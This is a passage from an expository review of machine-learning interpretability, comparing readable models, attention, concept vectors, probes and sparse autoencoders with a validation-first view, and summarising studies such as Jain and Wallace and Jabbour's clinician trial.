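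Randomness in the outcomes may explain why such sets are often large. Two prisoners with identical records can behave differently after release, and no model can predict the difference from those records. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describe how this noise leads analysts to use simpler classes of models, because complicated models fit the noise and do worse on new cases. A larger share of the models in these simpler classes comes close to the best, which, by the argument about neighbourhoods, suggests that even simpler models will be accurate enough.

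Semenova and colleagues tested part of this on 52 public data tables. In every table, as they allowed deeper decision trees or more complex polynomials, the training error first fell and then levelled off, while the share of near-best models shrank. This suggests that extra complexity soon stops helping within those two families of model, but it does not show that a simple model can match the best black box. They also found that different learning methods tended to perform similarly where the Rashomon set, the set of near-best models, was large. A developer can therefore run several standard methods first, and if they all do about equally well, a search for a readable model is probably worthwhile.

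Finding such a model can still take an impractical amount of computation. Reading the model a developer picks shows only which features that model uses. If many models predict equally well, some may rely on different features.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that the argument is weaker for problems with little noise. For example, whether a photograph contains a chair does not depend on chance, and complex networks do much better than simple models on images and language.

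### How much accuracy readable models give up

Rudin's experience supports the claim about tables. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the learning methods differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team could read the models, which helped them correct the data, and those corrections improved the predictions more than changing the method did.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that tried both kinds of model, on 430 datasets in all. Neither kind was consistently better, though networks tended to do better with more data. But 70% of the networks whose depth the papers reported had only one hidden layer, so the review mostly compares additive models with small, old-fashioned networks.

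*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares current methods on 51 carefully chosen tables. When each model was tuned and several versions of it were combined, the best deep networks did at least as well as boosted trees, which are also black boxes. Large pretrained networks did best on small tables, even without tuning. The benchmark ranks methods by Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. Based on the later ratings in *TabAbax* (2026), a tuned linear model would be expected to beat LightGBM, a popular method built from many decision trees, about one time in four. Newer pretrained networks have done better still, and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports the top score for one of them on TabArena's 13 regression tables, where the task is to predict a number.

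An Elo rating measures how often a model wins but not by how much, so these results are compatible with Rudin's view that the differences are usually tiny. *XNNTab* (2025) reports actual scores on seven tables. Compared with XGBoost, a strong black box, logistic regression's F1 score was 0.015 to 0.149 lower on four tables and more than 0.4 lower on the other three. Decision trees scored at most 0.19 lower, and a new kind of network that *XNNTab* classes as fully interpretable scored at most 0.064 lower. The gap therefore depends greatly on which readable model one tries, and Rudin considers linear models too simple for most problems.

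Additive models cannot capture some patterns, even with terms for pairs of features. Suppose the label is "yes" when an odd number of three independent yes-or-no features are present, each of which is present half the time. Knowing any two of them leaves the chance of a "yes" at one half, so neither single-feature curves nor pair terms help. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) predicts that additive models will lose accuracy where such higher-order combinations dominate, but finds them generally competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets.

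Readable models may cope better with unfamiliar cases. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model that includes pairs of features. Without tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 methods on 100 regression tables and 7th of 32 on classification. They then removed whole regions from the training data of 22 regression tables and tested on those regions. On average, the additive model's score (1 is perfect) fell by 0.247 less than LightGBM's. Two tables account for more than half of that advantage, but the median difference was still about 0.12, and the additive model's score fell less on 18 of the 22. The experiment did not test what happens when the link between a feature and the label breaks. An additive model can learn a shortcut as easily as any other, as the asthma case shows.

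Accuracy can also conflict with readability within this family. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) finds that the pair maps in accurate additive models are often too irregular to check against what experts know. Koike therefore limits every pair term to a smooth, lopsided hill. On six tabular datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pair terms.

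### Readable parts of image models

Short rules about pixels would make little sense, so readable image models need another form. Rudin describes prototype networks, which imitate how a birdwatcher explains an identification by pointing to the head or the throat. During training, the network picks out parts of training pictures as prototypes, for example the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It then classifies a new picture in three steps:

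1. Compare the parts of the picture with each prototype.
2. Record how similar the best-matching part is.
3. Multiply each similarity by a weight and add them up to get a score for each class.

The network uses these similarities in its calculation, so a user who sees them sees part of that calculation rather than a later reconstruction. According to Rudin, prototype networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were derived from, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes the same claim.

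The word "similar" is the weak point, because the network measures similarity between long lists of internal numbers, while people see only the two picture parts. They may assume that two heads match because of their markings when the network has matched the blurred green behind them. Researchers could find out which feature mattered by editing the colour or background of one part and checking whether the similarity falls, but then the supposedly readable model needs the same kind of test as a black box.

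A concept bottleneck model uses words instead of picture parts. A network scores a fixed list of concepts, such as "webbed feet" and "hooked beak", and a simple second model chooses the class from those scores alone. Developers need training pictures labelled with the concepts as well as the class. The design lets an expert correct a wrong concept and see what the decision would then be. (Researchers also look for concepts inside ordinary networks, which nobody trained to use them.)

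Concept scores can carry information about more than the named concept. Suppose a network gives "webbed feet" a score of 0.95 for waterbirds on water and 0.85 for waterbirds on land. Both scores count as "yes", so a test of the concept finds no errors. But the model that predicts the class from these scores can infer the background from the difference, and training both models together to predict the class encourages this. Passing on only "yes" or "no" prevents it, but reduces accuracy if the listed concepts leave out something useful. The network can still recognise webbed feet by the water around them.

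In both designs, people can read the last step of the calculation, while an ordinary network does the rest. Rudin allows for such designs by describing a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones.

### A test for readability

People usually judge by intuition whether a model is interpretable. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a test. The developer divides the model into parts and states what each part does, with evidence that the intended audience would accept. The developer then explains how the parts combine, supported by the same standard of evidence, until the explanation covers the whole model.

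A regression with five features is easy to understand. With 10,000 features, one can still state what each weight does, but saying that all 10,000 contributions are added together tells the audience almost nothing unless the features fall into meaningful groups. Verma's word-counting classifier, with 50,000 weights, has this problem. So does Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting hospital readmissions, which has more than 4,000 terms. They showed the six largest terms for each of three patients rather than trying to explain the whole model.

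Merry and colleagues apply the test to PREDICT, a heart-disease risk model used by about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand. They explain its 12 features one by one, combine them into four groups, such as demographics and treatment, and then explain how the groups add up. This shows that a model in clinical use can pass the test. But they checked the explanation themselves and wrote it for people with experience of predictive models, so the demonstration is not evidence that doctors or patients would understand the explanation.

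Merry and colleagues' argument that densely connected networks fail their test is less convincing. Even a network with 37 nodes has 336 connections, and so about 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of connections, far too many to search blindly for meaningful parts. A guided search could still be possible. Merry and colleagues also acknowledge that passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for a model to count as explainable. A model that passes can still be wrong about the world.

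In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible. They acknowledge that there is no known interpretable form of large language models, which often leaves post-hoc methods as the only option.

This does not affect the bail score or the pneumonia model, which use tables with a few dozen meaningful columns. For such decisions, Rudin suggests banning black boxes where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Benchmarks give different figures for the average accuracy lost by using an interpretable model, and the loss varies widely from table to table, so the milder rule would at least show the loss for the particular decision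 being made.

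## The view that the answer lies inside the network

Rudin would replace networks that people cannot understand, but other researchers want to learn how they work. They object that a heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not which features the network detected there. A heatmap that highlights a zebra's flank would look much the same whether the network had used the stripes, the outline or the colour. To find out which it used, these researchers study the network's internal activity, meaning the numbers its neurons produce for a given picture or text.

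Much recent research takes this approach. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model sort 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% dealt with explanations in terms of concepts, meaning properties people have a word for, such as "striped". Another 19% tried to work out a network's internal calculation, and 18% dealt with heatmaps and other attributions. By contrast, 70.6% of the 34 researchers and practitioners in the team's survey had used attributions.

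### What attention weights are

Many people read attention weights as a record of what a model looked at. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied them in text classifiers that work in four steps:

1. An encoder turns each word into a list of numbers, its hidden state h. A recurrent encoder reads the text forwards and backwards, so each hidden state can reflect the whole text.
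2. A small learned function gives each hidden state a score s.
3. The network converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. The network multiplies each hidden state by its weight, adds them up and computes the output from the sum.

A weight of 0.67 on "waste" in a film review looks like evidence that this word decided the verdict. But the weight applies to the hidden state at that position, which may carry information about other words. The last step allows another mismatch. Before a final function turns it into a probability, the output is

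θ · (α₁h₁ + … + α_T h_T) = α₁(θ · h₁) + … + α_T(θ · h_T)

where θ is a list of learned output weights and T is the number of words. If the encoder has spread the verdict across the text, so that θ · h is about the same at every position, the attention weights can change completely without affecting the output.

### Two papers on attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention ranks words in the same order as two other measures of importance, gradients and the change in output when they deleted each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With a recurrent encoder, the agreement between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both. This supports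 their suspicion that the recurrent encoder causes the low agreement by mixing information between positions.

Next, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 both times. They concluded that showing readers the original highlights as the reason for the verdict would be misleading. In some cases changing the weights did alter the output, as when a model detected diabetes in hospital notes, probably because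 a few words are strong signs of the disease.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison of rankings convincing but objected to the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace chose substitutes separately for each text, whereas in a working model one trained component produces the weights for every text. An average film review has 179 words and punctuation marks, so many different sets of weights can produce the same output.

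Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second model to match the first model's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. It minimises

difference in predictions − λ · difference in attention

where λ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. They also tested whether attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. For this they trained a simple model that sees each word without its context and has to use weights supplied from elsewhere. The table gives F1 scores.

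| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews | Single review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Word by word, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Word by word, weights from the second model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

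The learned weights helped the word-by-word model on every task, so they are not arbitrary. The second model's weights helped it much less, except on anaemia. But on film reviews the second model itself scored 0.905, as good as the original, with very different attention. So a weaker form of Jain and Wallace's claim still holds: two complete models can classify equally well while attending to different words. On two further tasks, both about news or newsgroup topics, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones (0.960 against 0.964 and 0.934 against 0.942). Wiegreffe and Pinter consider such tasks useless for the debate, because attention cannot explain a model that doesn't need it.

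The two papers disagree more about what an explanation has to do than about the results. Jain and Wallace want an explanation to be faithful, and they take the fact that very different attention weights can give the same output as evidence that attention is not. Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that attention can be one explanation among several, and that a plausible account is enough for some purposes. They accept that the alternative weights should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention.

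Someone looking for shortcuts needs the stricter standard. The word-by-word test shows that attention picks out informative words, but a shortcut is informative too, and only deleting it shows whether the original verdict depended on it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments by Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith in which removing highly attended words often changed little, while removing words with low attention sometimes had drastic effects. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why people who want to know each word's importance use attention at all, when attribution methods exist for that purpose.

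### Bright spots on empty sky

Those experiments used recurrent networks, but most current models are transformers. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, often 196 of them, and adds one extra entry, the class token, which gathers information for the final decision. Every layer has several sets of attention weights, through which each entry draws on the others. Attention rollout is a common way to combine them into one heatmap. It averages the sets in each layer into a table A, mixes in the identity matrix I because each entry also passes on its own content, and multiplies the tables for all L layers:

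R = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁, where Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

Each patch's score is its entry in the class token's row of R. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that this calculation does not involve any particular class, so the heatmap cannot show why the network chose one class over another.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on 1,000 photographs. For a standard vision transformer, the brightest point of the rollout map fell inside the box around the object 64% of the time, against 61% for a random point. Some gradient methods did no better, while Grad-CAM reached 93%. Rollout was least affected by small changes to the picture, but its maps were nearly flat. A map that misses the object could still be correct if the network used the background, so these figures alone don't prove that rollout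 is unfaithful.

Better evidence comes from research into odd bright spots in attention maps. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that in large, well-trained models, about 2% of image patches have internal activity roughly ten times as strong as the rest. These patches tend to lie in uniform areas such as plain background, and they attract a lot of attention. The team trained simple classifiers on the activity of single patches to see what information it contained. The classifiers identified the type of aircraft in a picture 17.1% of the time from an ordinary patch and 79.1% of the time from an unusual one. The unusual patches held less information about their own position and pixels.

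Darcet and colleagues infer that the network reuses patches with little content to store information about the whole picture. When they retrained the models with a few added blank entries, called registers, the bright spots disappeared and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. A bright patch of sky in an attention map is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on sky, because the network may be using information about the aeroplane that it has stored there.

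In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the spots in one CLIP-type model to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. They could move the spots to any patch by editing the activity of these neurons, and even arrange them in the shape of a heart. When they moved the spots into an extra entry outside the picture, the attention maps looked much cleaner, but the model's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. As in the text experiments, the model's verdicts hardly changed despite a large change in attention.

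Transformers also allow a more direct test, because they can process a picture with patches missing. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) remove one patch at a time and record how far the confidence in the correct class falls. They divide the largest fall for a patch outside the object's box by the largest fall for a patch inside it, so a ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box. They found that networks with the same design but different training relied on the object's surroundings to quite different degrees. The method is a form of occlusion that removes patches instead of covering them with grey squares, and it can also miss cues that cover many patches.

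### A direction for stripes

Attention weights and patch removal both concern positions in the input. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to ask about properties such as "striped" instead. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), works on a network that nobody trained to use the concept, unlike the concept bottleneck models described earlier:

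1. Collect pictures that show the concept, and some random pictures for comparison.
2. Run them all through the network and record the activity at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activity. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each picture x of the class in question, such as "zebra", calculate how the class score changes when the activity moves slightly along v. If a(x) is the activity and h turns activity into a class score, this sensitivity is S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v.
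5. Report the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive. This is the TCAV score.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and reject a concept unless its score differs reliably from 0.5.

Researchers testing widely used image networks found that stripes mattered for "zebra" and that "female" was highly relevant to "apron". With only 30 pictures per concept, they also found that arms mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. This agreed with earlier work in which a program's image of a network's ideal dumbbell included an arm holding it.

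"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV against a known answer, using pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. It trained four networks, varying how often the captions were correct, then tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have learned to use the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty online workers used heatmaps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The workers did not judge TCAV scores, so the experiment does not directly compare how well people understand the two methods.

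A network that graded diabetic eye damage on a five-point scale shows how a doctor might use TCAV. TCAV gave one type of aneurysm a high score for the "mild" grade, though doctors associate it with a more severe grade. The network did often grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor who advised the team wanted to make the network rely less on this sign.

The TCAV score measures how often a concept raises the class score, but not by how much. Suppose the cow detector from earlier had o and b as its internal activity. Its sensitivity to grass is 0.10 + 0.55o, which is positive for every picture of a cow, so grass gets the highest possible score of 1. Grass would also score 1 if the detector were 0.05 + 0.90o + 0.001b, whose output barely depends on grass. Kim and colleagues mention the option of using the size of the sensitivity instead.

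The vector can also point in the wrong direction. Suppose one neuron's activity is the concept plus some noise, and a second neuron's activity is the same noise alone. The best way to separate the two sets of pictures is to subtract the second neuron, a suppressor variable, from the first, which removes the noise. The vector therefore points along (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first neuron, so its true direction is (1, 0). Now suppose the class score depends only on the second neuron and falls as its activity rises. Moving along (1, −1) then raises the class score for every picture, so TCAV gives the concept a score of 1 although the concept has no effect on the class score.

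*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) demonstrates this problem with simulated activity and recommends estimating the pattern of activity that goes with the concept instead of the direction that best separates the pictures. Here, the difference between the average activity with and without the concept would give the correct answer because the noise averages out. Other problems remain. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that the vector depends on which random pictures are used and on chance in training the classifier. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that vectors for "striped" from different layers were not equivalent and may capture different parts of the concept.

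### Present but not used

Even a correct vector shows only that the network's activity differs when the concept is in the picture. A simple classifier trained to read a concept from that activity is called a probe. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it for its output. For example, Bender and colleagues' disease classifier did not use the scanner fingerprint once scanner and diagnosis were unlinked.

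Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested the difference on skin-cancer networks. They trained ten networks, adding an artificial microscope lens to a different share of the melanoma images for each, from 0% to 90%. The 0% network had never seen the lens, so it could not have learned to use it. The team then examined this network with new sets of images in which the lens and melanoma were increasingly correlated. As the correlation rose, a probe gave the lens more importance, up to 12% of the total for all the concepts and diagnoses tested, which showed that the probe was measuring a property of the test images rather than of the network. Two kinds of concept vector also gave the lens substantial importance.

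ICON, their own method, divides up the variation in a layer's activity:

1 = shares of the listed concepts + share of the diagnosis + unexplained share

Where concepts overlap, the method assigns the shared part to the stronger one. In the last two layers of the clean network, the lens's relative importance was below 1% on every set of images. Across the ten networks, its relative importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43% as the accuracy each network owed to the lens increased. The lens was present in the early layers of both a clean network and one trained with the lens on 40% of melanomas, but only the clean network filtered it out before the output.

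The unexplained share is useful because it can indicate that the list lacks a concept the network uses. Like Shapley values, ICON still needs a rule for assigning the overlap between concepts. If a network used two artefacts that nearly always appear together, the weaker could seem unimportant. A simpler method can sometimes do as well. In simulations with known answers, ICON was clearly the most accurate in the inner layers, but at the output a version of ordinary regression had a slightly smaller error (0.14 against ICON's 0.15).

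Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses particular activity by copying that activity from one run into another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied it to a vision transformer that counts black shapes without error. They ran the network on a picture with two shapes and on the same picture with one shape removed, then copied the activity at one position in one layer from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from 1 to 2, the copied activity influences the answer.

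| Activity | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with shapes, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Patches with shapes, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Class token, middle layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Class token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

Surprisingly, in the first row, copying the activity for a shape that appears in both pictures changed the answer, even though a probe could barely read the count from it. So a probe can miss information that affects the answer, as well as find information that doesn't. With more shapes, copying often moved the answer towards the right count without reaching it. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern across 20 pairs of pictures, but their network had a simple task and artificial pictures. Copying a single patch can also fail to change the answer when other patches hold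 the same information.

Their experiments and those of Rane and colleagues leave little doubt that a probe alone cannot establish what a network relies on. If a probe detects a suspected shortcut, that is a reason to run an intervention.

### Splitting the activity and switching parts off

Single neurons are hard to intervene on because one neuron may respond to several things, such as the coloured patch and the lesion in Le and colleagues' skin images. This is also a problem for tools that label neurons in bulk, such as Network Dissection, a 2017 method that Delzer and Bender list among the main ways to describe a whole model. It compares the parts of an image where each neuron is active with the objects, textures and colours that people have marked, then names the neuron after the concept that overlaps best. A neuron that responds to both patch and lesion would get at most one name, and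 that name would describe what the neuron responds to, not how the network uses it.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture. It is a small extra network, trained on the activity a of one layer, that rewrites this activity as a sum of many features:

z = ReLU(Wa + c), â = z₁d₁ + … + z_K d_K + e

Each dₖ is a direction in the layer, and zₖ is how strongly feature k is active. The lists c and e are learned constants, and W is a table of learned weights. K is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Training makes

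‖a − â‖² + λ · (z₁ + … + z_K)

small. The first term asks for an accurate copy of the activity, and the second penalises features for being active, so that only a few are active for any one picture. The sum has the same form as the one Schnake and colleagues use for pictures, but it describes the network's activity instead of the pixels. Nobody has to list the concepts in advance. A person looks at the pictures that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name.

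To switch feature k off, researchers subtract zₖdₖ from the activity and let the rest of the network run. If the cow detector had a feature for grass, switching it off would lower the output, just as removing the grass from the picture does. This tests whether the output depends on the feature, not just whether the feature is present. But a feature called "grass" may respond to any green texture, and several features may together produce the effect, so that switching off one changes little. The autoencoder also copies the activity imperfectly, and a shortcut could be in the part it fails to reproduce.

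Researchers have run the same kind of experiment on neurons and concept vectors, with mixed results. Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by removing the parts most responsive to text. Jiang and colleagues made a CLIP-type model 43% more robust to misleading written words. The unusual bright patches lose their local content, so the team moved them onto the words. This method requires knowing where the words are.

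Simpler repairs that don't require finding a concept inside the network can work as well or better. Delzer and Bender compared one such repair, retraining only the last layer, with P-ClArC, which finds the shortcut's direction with a concept activation vector. P-ClArC did better on the watermarked faces but worse on the ovarian follicles. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue more broadly that explainability research as a whole, in which they include sparse autoencoders, lacks a clear empirical signal of progress. They exempt work on the inside of networks that aims only at scientific understanding.

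Accuracy can also fall when researchers switch off neurons that do not represent anything in the image. When Jiang and colleagues set the neurons behind the bright spots to zero, the model's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%, but moving the same activity to an entry outside the picture did not reduce accuracy. These neurons were necessary for the network's internal bookkeeping and did not represent anything in the photographs.

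## The view that validation matters more than explanation

Researchers who look inside a network still have to run experiments to learn whether what they find affects the output. Some critics would skip looking inside and just test the classifier. They think a hospital should ask how well a classifier performs on the patients it will be used on, and whether it improves on what doctors do now. They care much less about how it reaches its answers.

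### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) present and then answer the sceptical argument that the aim is treatments that work, so if trials show that a black box is effective, knowing why is secondary.

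Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials later showed that they were wrong. Researchers hoped that high doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A would prevent lung cancer in people at high risk, but they stopped one large trial early because the people taking the supplements had higher rates of lung cancer and death. A doctor who trusts a classifier because its reasoning sounds sensible could make the same kind of mistake.

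The sceptics want rules for classifiers similar to those for drugs. Developers would state which patients and decisions a model is for, as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats. They would test the model on held-out data from the original source (internal validation) and on data from elsewhere (external validation), compare it with ordinary care in a trial, and keep checking it once it is in use. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) calls rigorous validation a more direct way to reach the goals people associate with explanation, and warns against requiring medical models to be explainable. Badgeley and colleagues' work on hip fractures supports this view, because they discovered that their model depended on hospital variables by testing it on better-matched patients, without using a heatmap.

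A requirement to use readable models could also harm patients. Suppose a black box finds 90 of every 100 cancers and the best readable model finds 88. Anyone who insists on the readable model has to say what patients gain in return for the two additional cancers it misses.

Cinà and colleagues think the comparison with drugs is misguided. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because users need some knowledge of how a complex tool works to control its failures. Medicine's acceptance of unexplained drugs may also be a shortcoming rather than an example to follow. They add that nobody has to choose between testing and explanation, since thorough testing should happen anyway. That seems right, but it doesn't show what a hospital gains from an explanation of a model that has already passed its tests.

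### One word for several aims

A second sceptical argument is that people who ask for interpretability want different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) notes that the usual test scores are calculated from only predictions and correct labels. People who also want an interpretation must care about something the scores don't measure, and Lipton finds several possibilities in the literature.

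One reason people want explanations is to decide whether to trust a model. If trust means confidence that the model will perform well, a good enough test result should provide it. If it means being comfortable handing over control, people also need to know which cases the model gets wrong. Relying on a model that errs only where people also err does no extra harm, but a model that fails on cases people find easy may always need supervision. A hospital can check for this by comparing the model's mistakes with those of its doctors. Other people want to learn about causes, which usually takes an experiment, or to know whether the model will work in a new place, which external validation can test. Others want to know whether its decisions are fair, which an auditor can partly assess by comparing error rates between groups.

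The philosopher Maya Krishnan takes this variety as grounds for scepticism about interpretability. According to the summary of the argument in *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021), interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as fairness or reliability, and concentrating on it distracts from other ways of achieving those goals. Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of an output from its justification. Someone who asks a person to justify an answer does not want to hear which neurons fired. Similarly, an accurate account of which units in a network were active could still give no reason to accept the output.

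Lipton does not go as far as Krishnan, and thinks interpretation can serve important aims that are hard to put into a formula. For example, a company may want its hiring program to be ethical and lawful as well as good at predicting productivity, and nobody knows how to write all of that into a loss function. Lipton argues that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in what sense, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state its purpose and show that it achieves it.

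Lipton also warns that developers who reward explanations for pleasing people may end up with explanations that are plausible but false. People already produce such explanations, and he cites reports that universities have attributed admissions decisions to virtues such as "leadership" when the wording disguised racial or gender discrimination.

### Reassurance about a single patient

Ghassemi and colleagues criticize explanations of individual decisions. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi's group accepts that explanations can be useful for studying a model in general. But a doctor looking at a heatmap for a single patient often cannot tell whether the explanation makes sense, and relies on intuition instead. A heatmap that highlights a kidney, like one that highlights a zebra's flank, does not show what the network detected there.

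Researchers still treat a heatmap that highlights the expected place as evidence of good reasoning. In *Explainable transfer learning ensemble AI model for lung ultrasound pneumothorax detection* (2026), five experts rated 84.2% of the areas highlighted by a model that detects collapsed lungs as clinically relevant, and the paper concludes that the model's decision-making "aligns effectively with clinical expectations". The ratings show only that the highlighted areas were where a specialist would look. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues call the likely result "ersatz understanding", a false impression that we now understand the black box better.

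Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mostly concerns images, because a doctor can interpret an entry in a medical record but not a single pixel. If the explanation for a prediction is the patient's blood glucose and body mass index, the doctor can consider whether that is sensible.

An experiment with simulated patients shows why even this can go wrong. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) invented a kidney disease with known causes, simulated 20,000 patients and trained a black-box model to diagnose the disease in hospital. The model performed well on 100,000 new patients, with an AUC of 0.80 and accurate risk estimates. The researchers then used SHAP values to explain the model.

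| Feature | True effect on kidney disease | What the SHAP values showed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Raises the risk by raising blood pressure | Least important feature |
| Age | Raises the risk | Older patients had lower predicted risk |
| Insulin prescription | None | Most important feature, raising predicted risk |

The model was working correctly and, apparently, so were the SHAP values. Smoking had little effect on the predictions because the model also used each patient's blood pressure, which contained most of the same information. Older age unexpectedly lowered the predicted risk because all the patients were in hospital. Old people are there for many reasons, while a young person in hospital is more likely to be there because of kidney disease. Insulin was a sign of diabetes, which does cause kidney disease but was missing from the data.

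A doctor who judged this model by whether its explanation sounded right might reject it, even though it works well for its intended patients. A patient who took the explanation as advice might stop taking insulin. Carriero and colleagues point out that the same would happen with a fully readable model, since the patterns come from the data. Such explanations describe what a model learned, which in their view makes them poor tools for judging whether it is medically plausible. An implausible explanation can still be a useful warning. A surprising age effect is a good reason to ask how the patients got into the dataset, and here the answer would also show that the model may fail outside hospitals.

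### Clinicians with a biased model

In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect doctors from a bad model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant saw descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

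The clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI help, to set a baseline. In the next six, they saw a model's predictions, three times from a reasonably accurate model and three times from one the team had deliberately biased. The ninth case came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The team randomly chose which clinicians would also see heatmaps with the model's predictions. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and whose heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

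Without AI help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model seriously reduced clinicians' accuracy, and the heatmaps did not reliably prevent this. Adding them improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A useful effect therefore remains possible, since 7.2 points would be more than half of the lost accuracy. But the team had tried to make the fault easy to notice. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heatmaps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness, and that the team had expected clinicians to see this and ignore the predictions.

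The participants answered a web survey and were younger than the average clinician, so doctors on a ward might behave differently. The task itself may matter more. Seeing a bright patch on a bone, the clinician has to infer that the model is reading age from the skeleton, that it uses age as a substitute for signs of infection, and that its prediction for this patient is therefore worthless. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves on snow, explanations did seem to help. But those participants had studied machine learning, and the researchers asked them how the classifier worked and whether they trusted it. Jabbour's clinicians had a patient to diagnose. (People who audit a model for hidden shortcuts have a different task again.)

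### Newer studies of doctors

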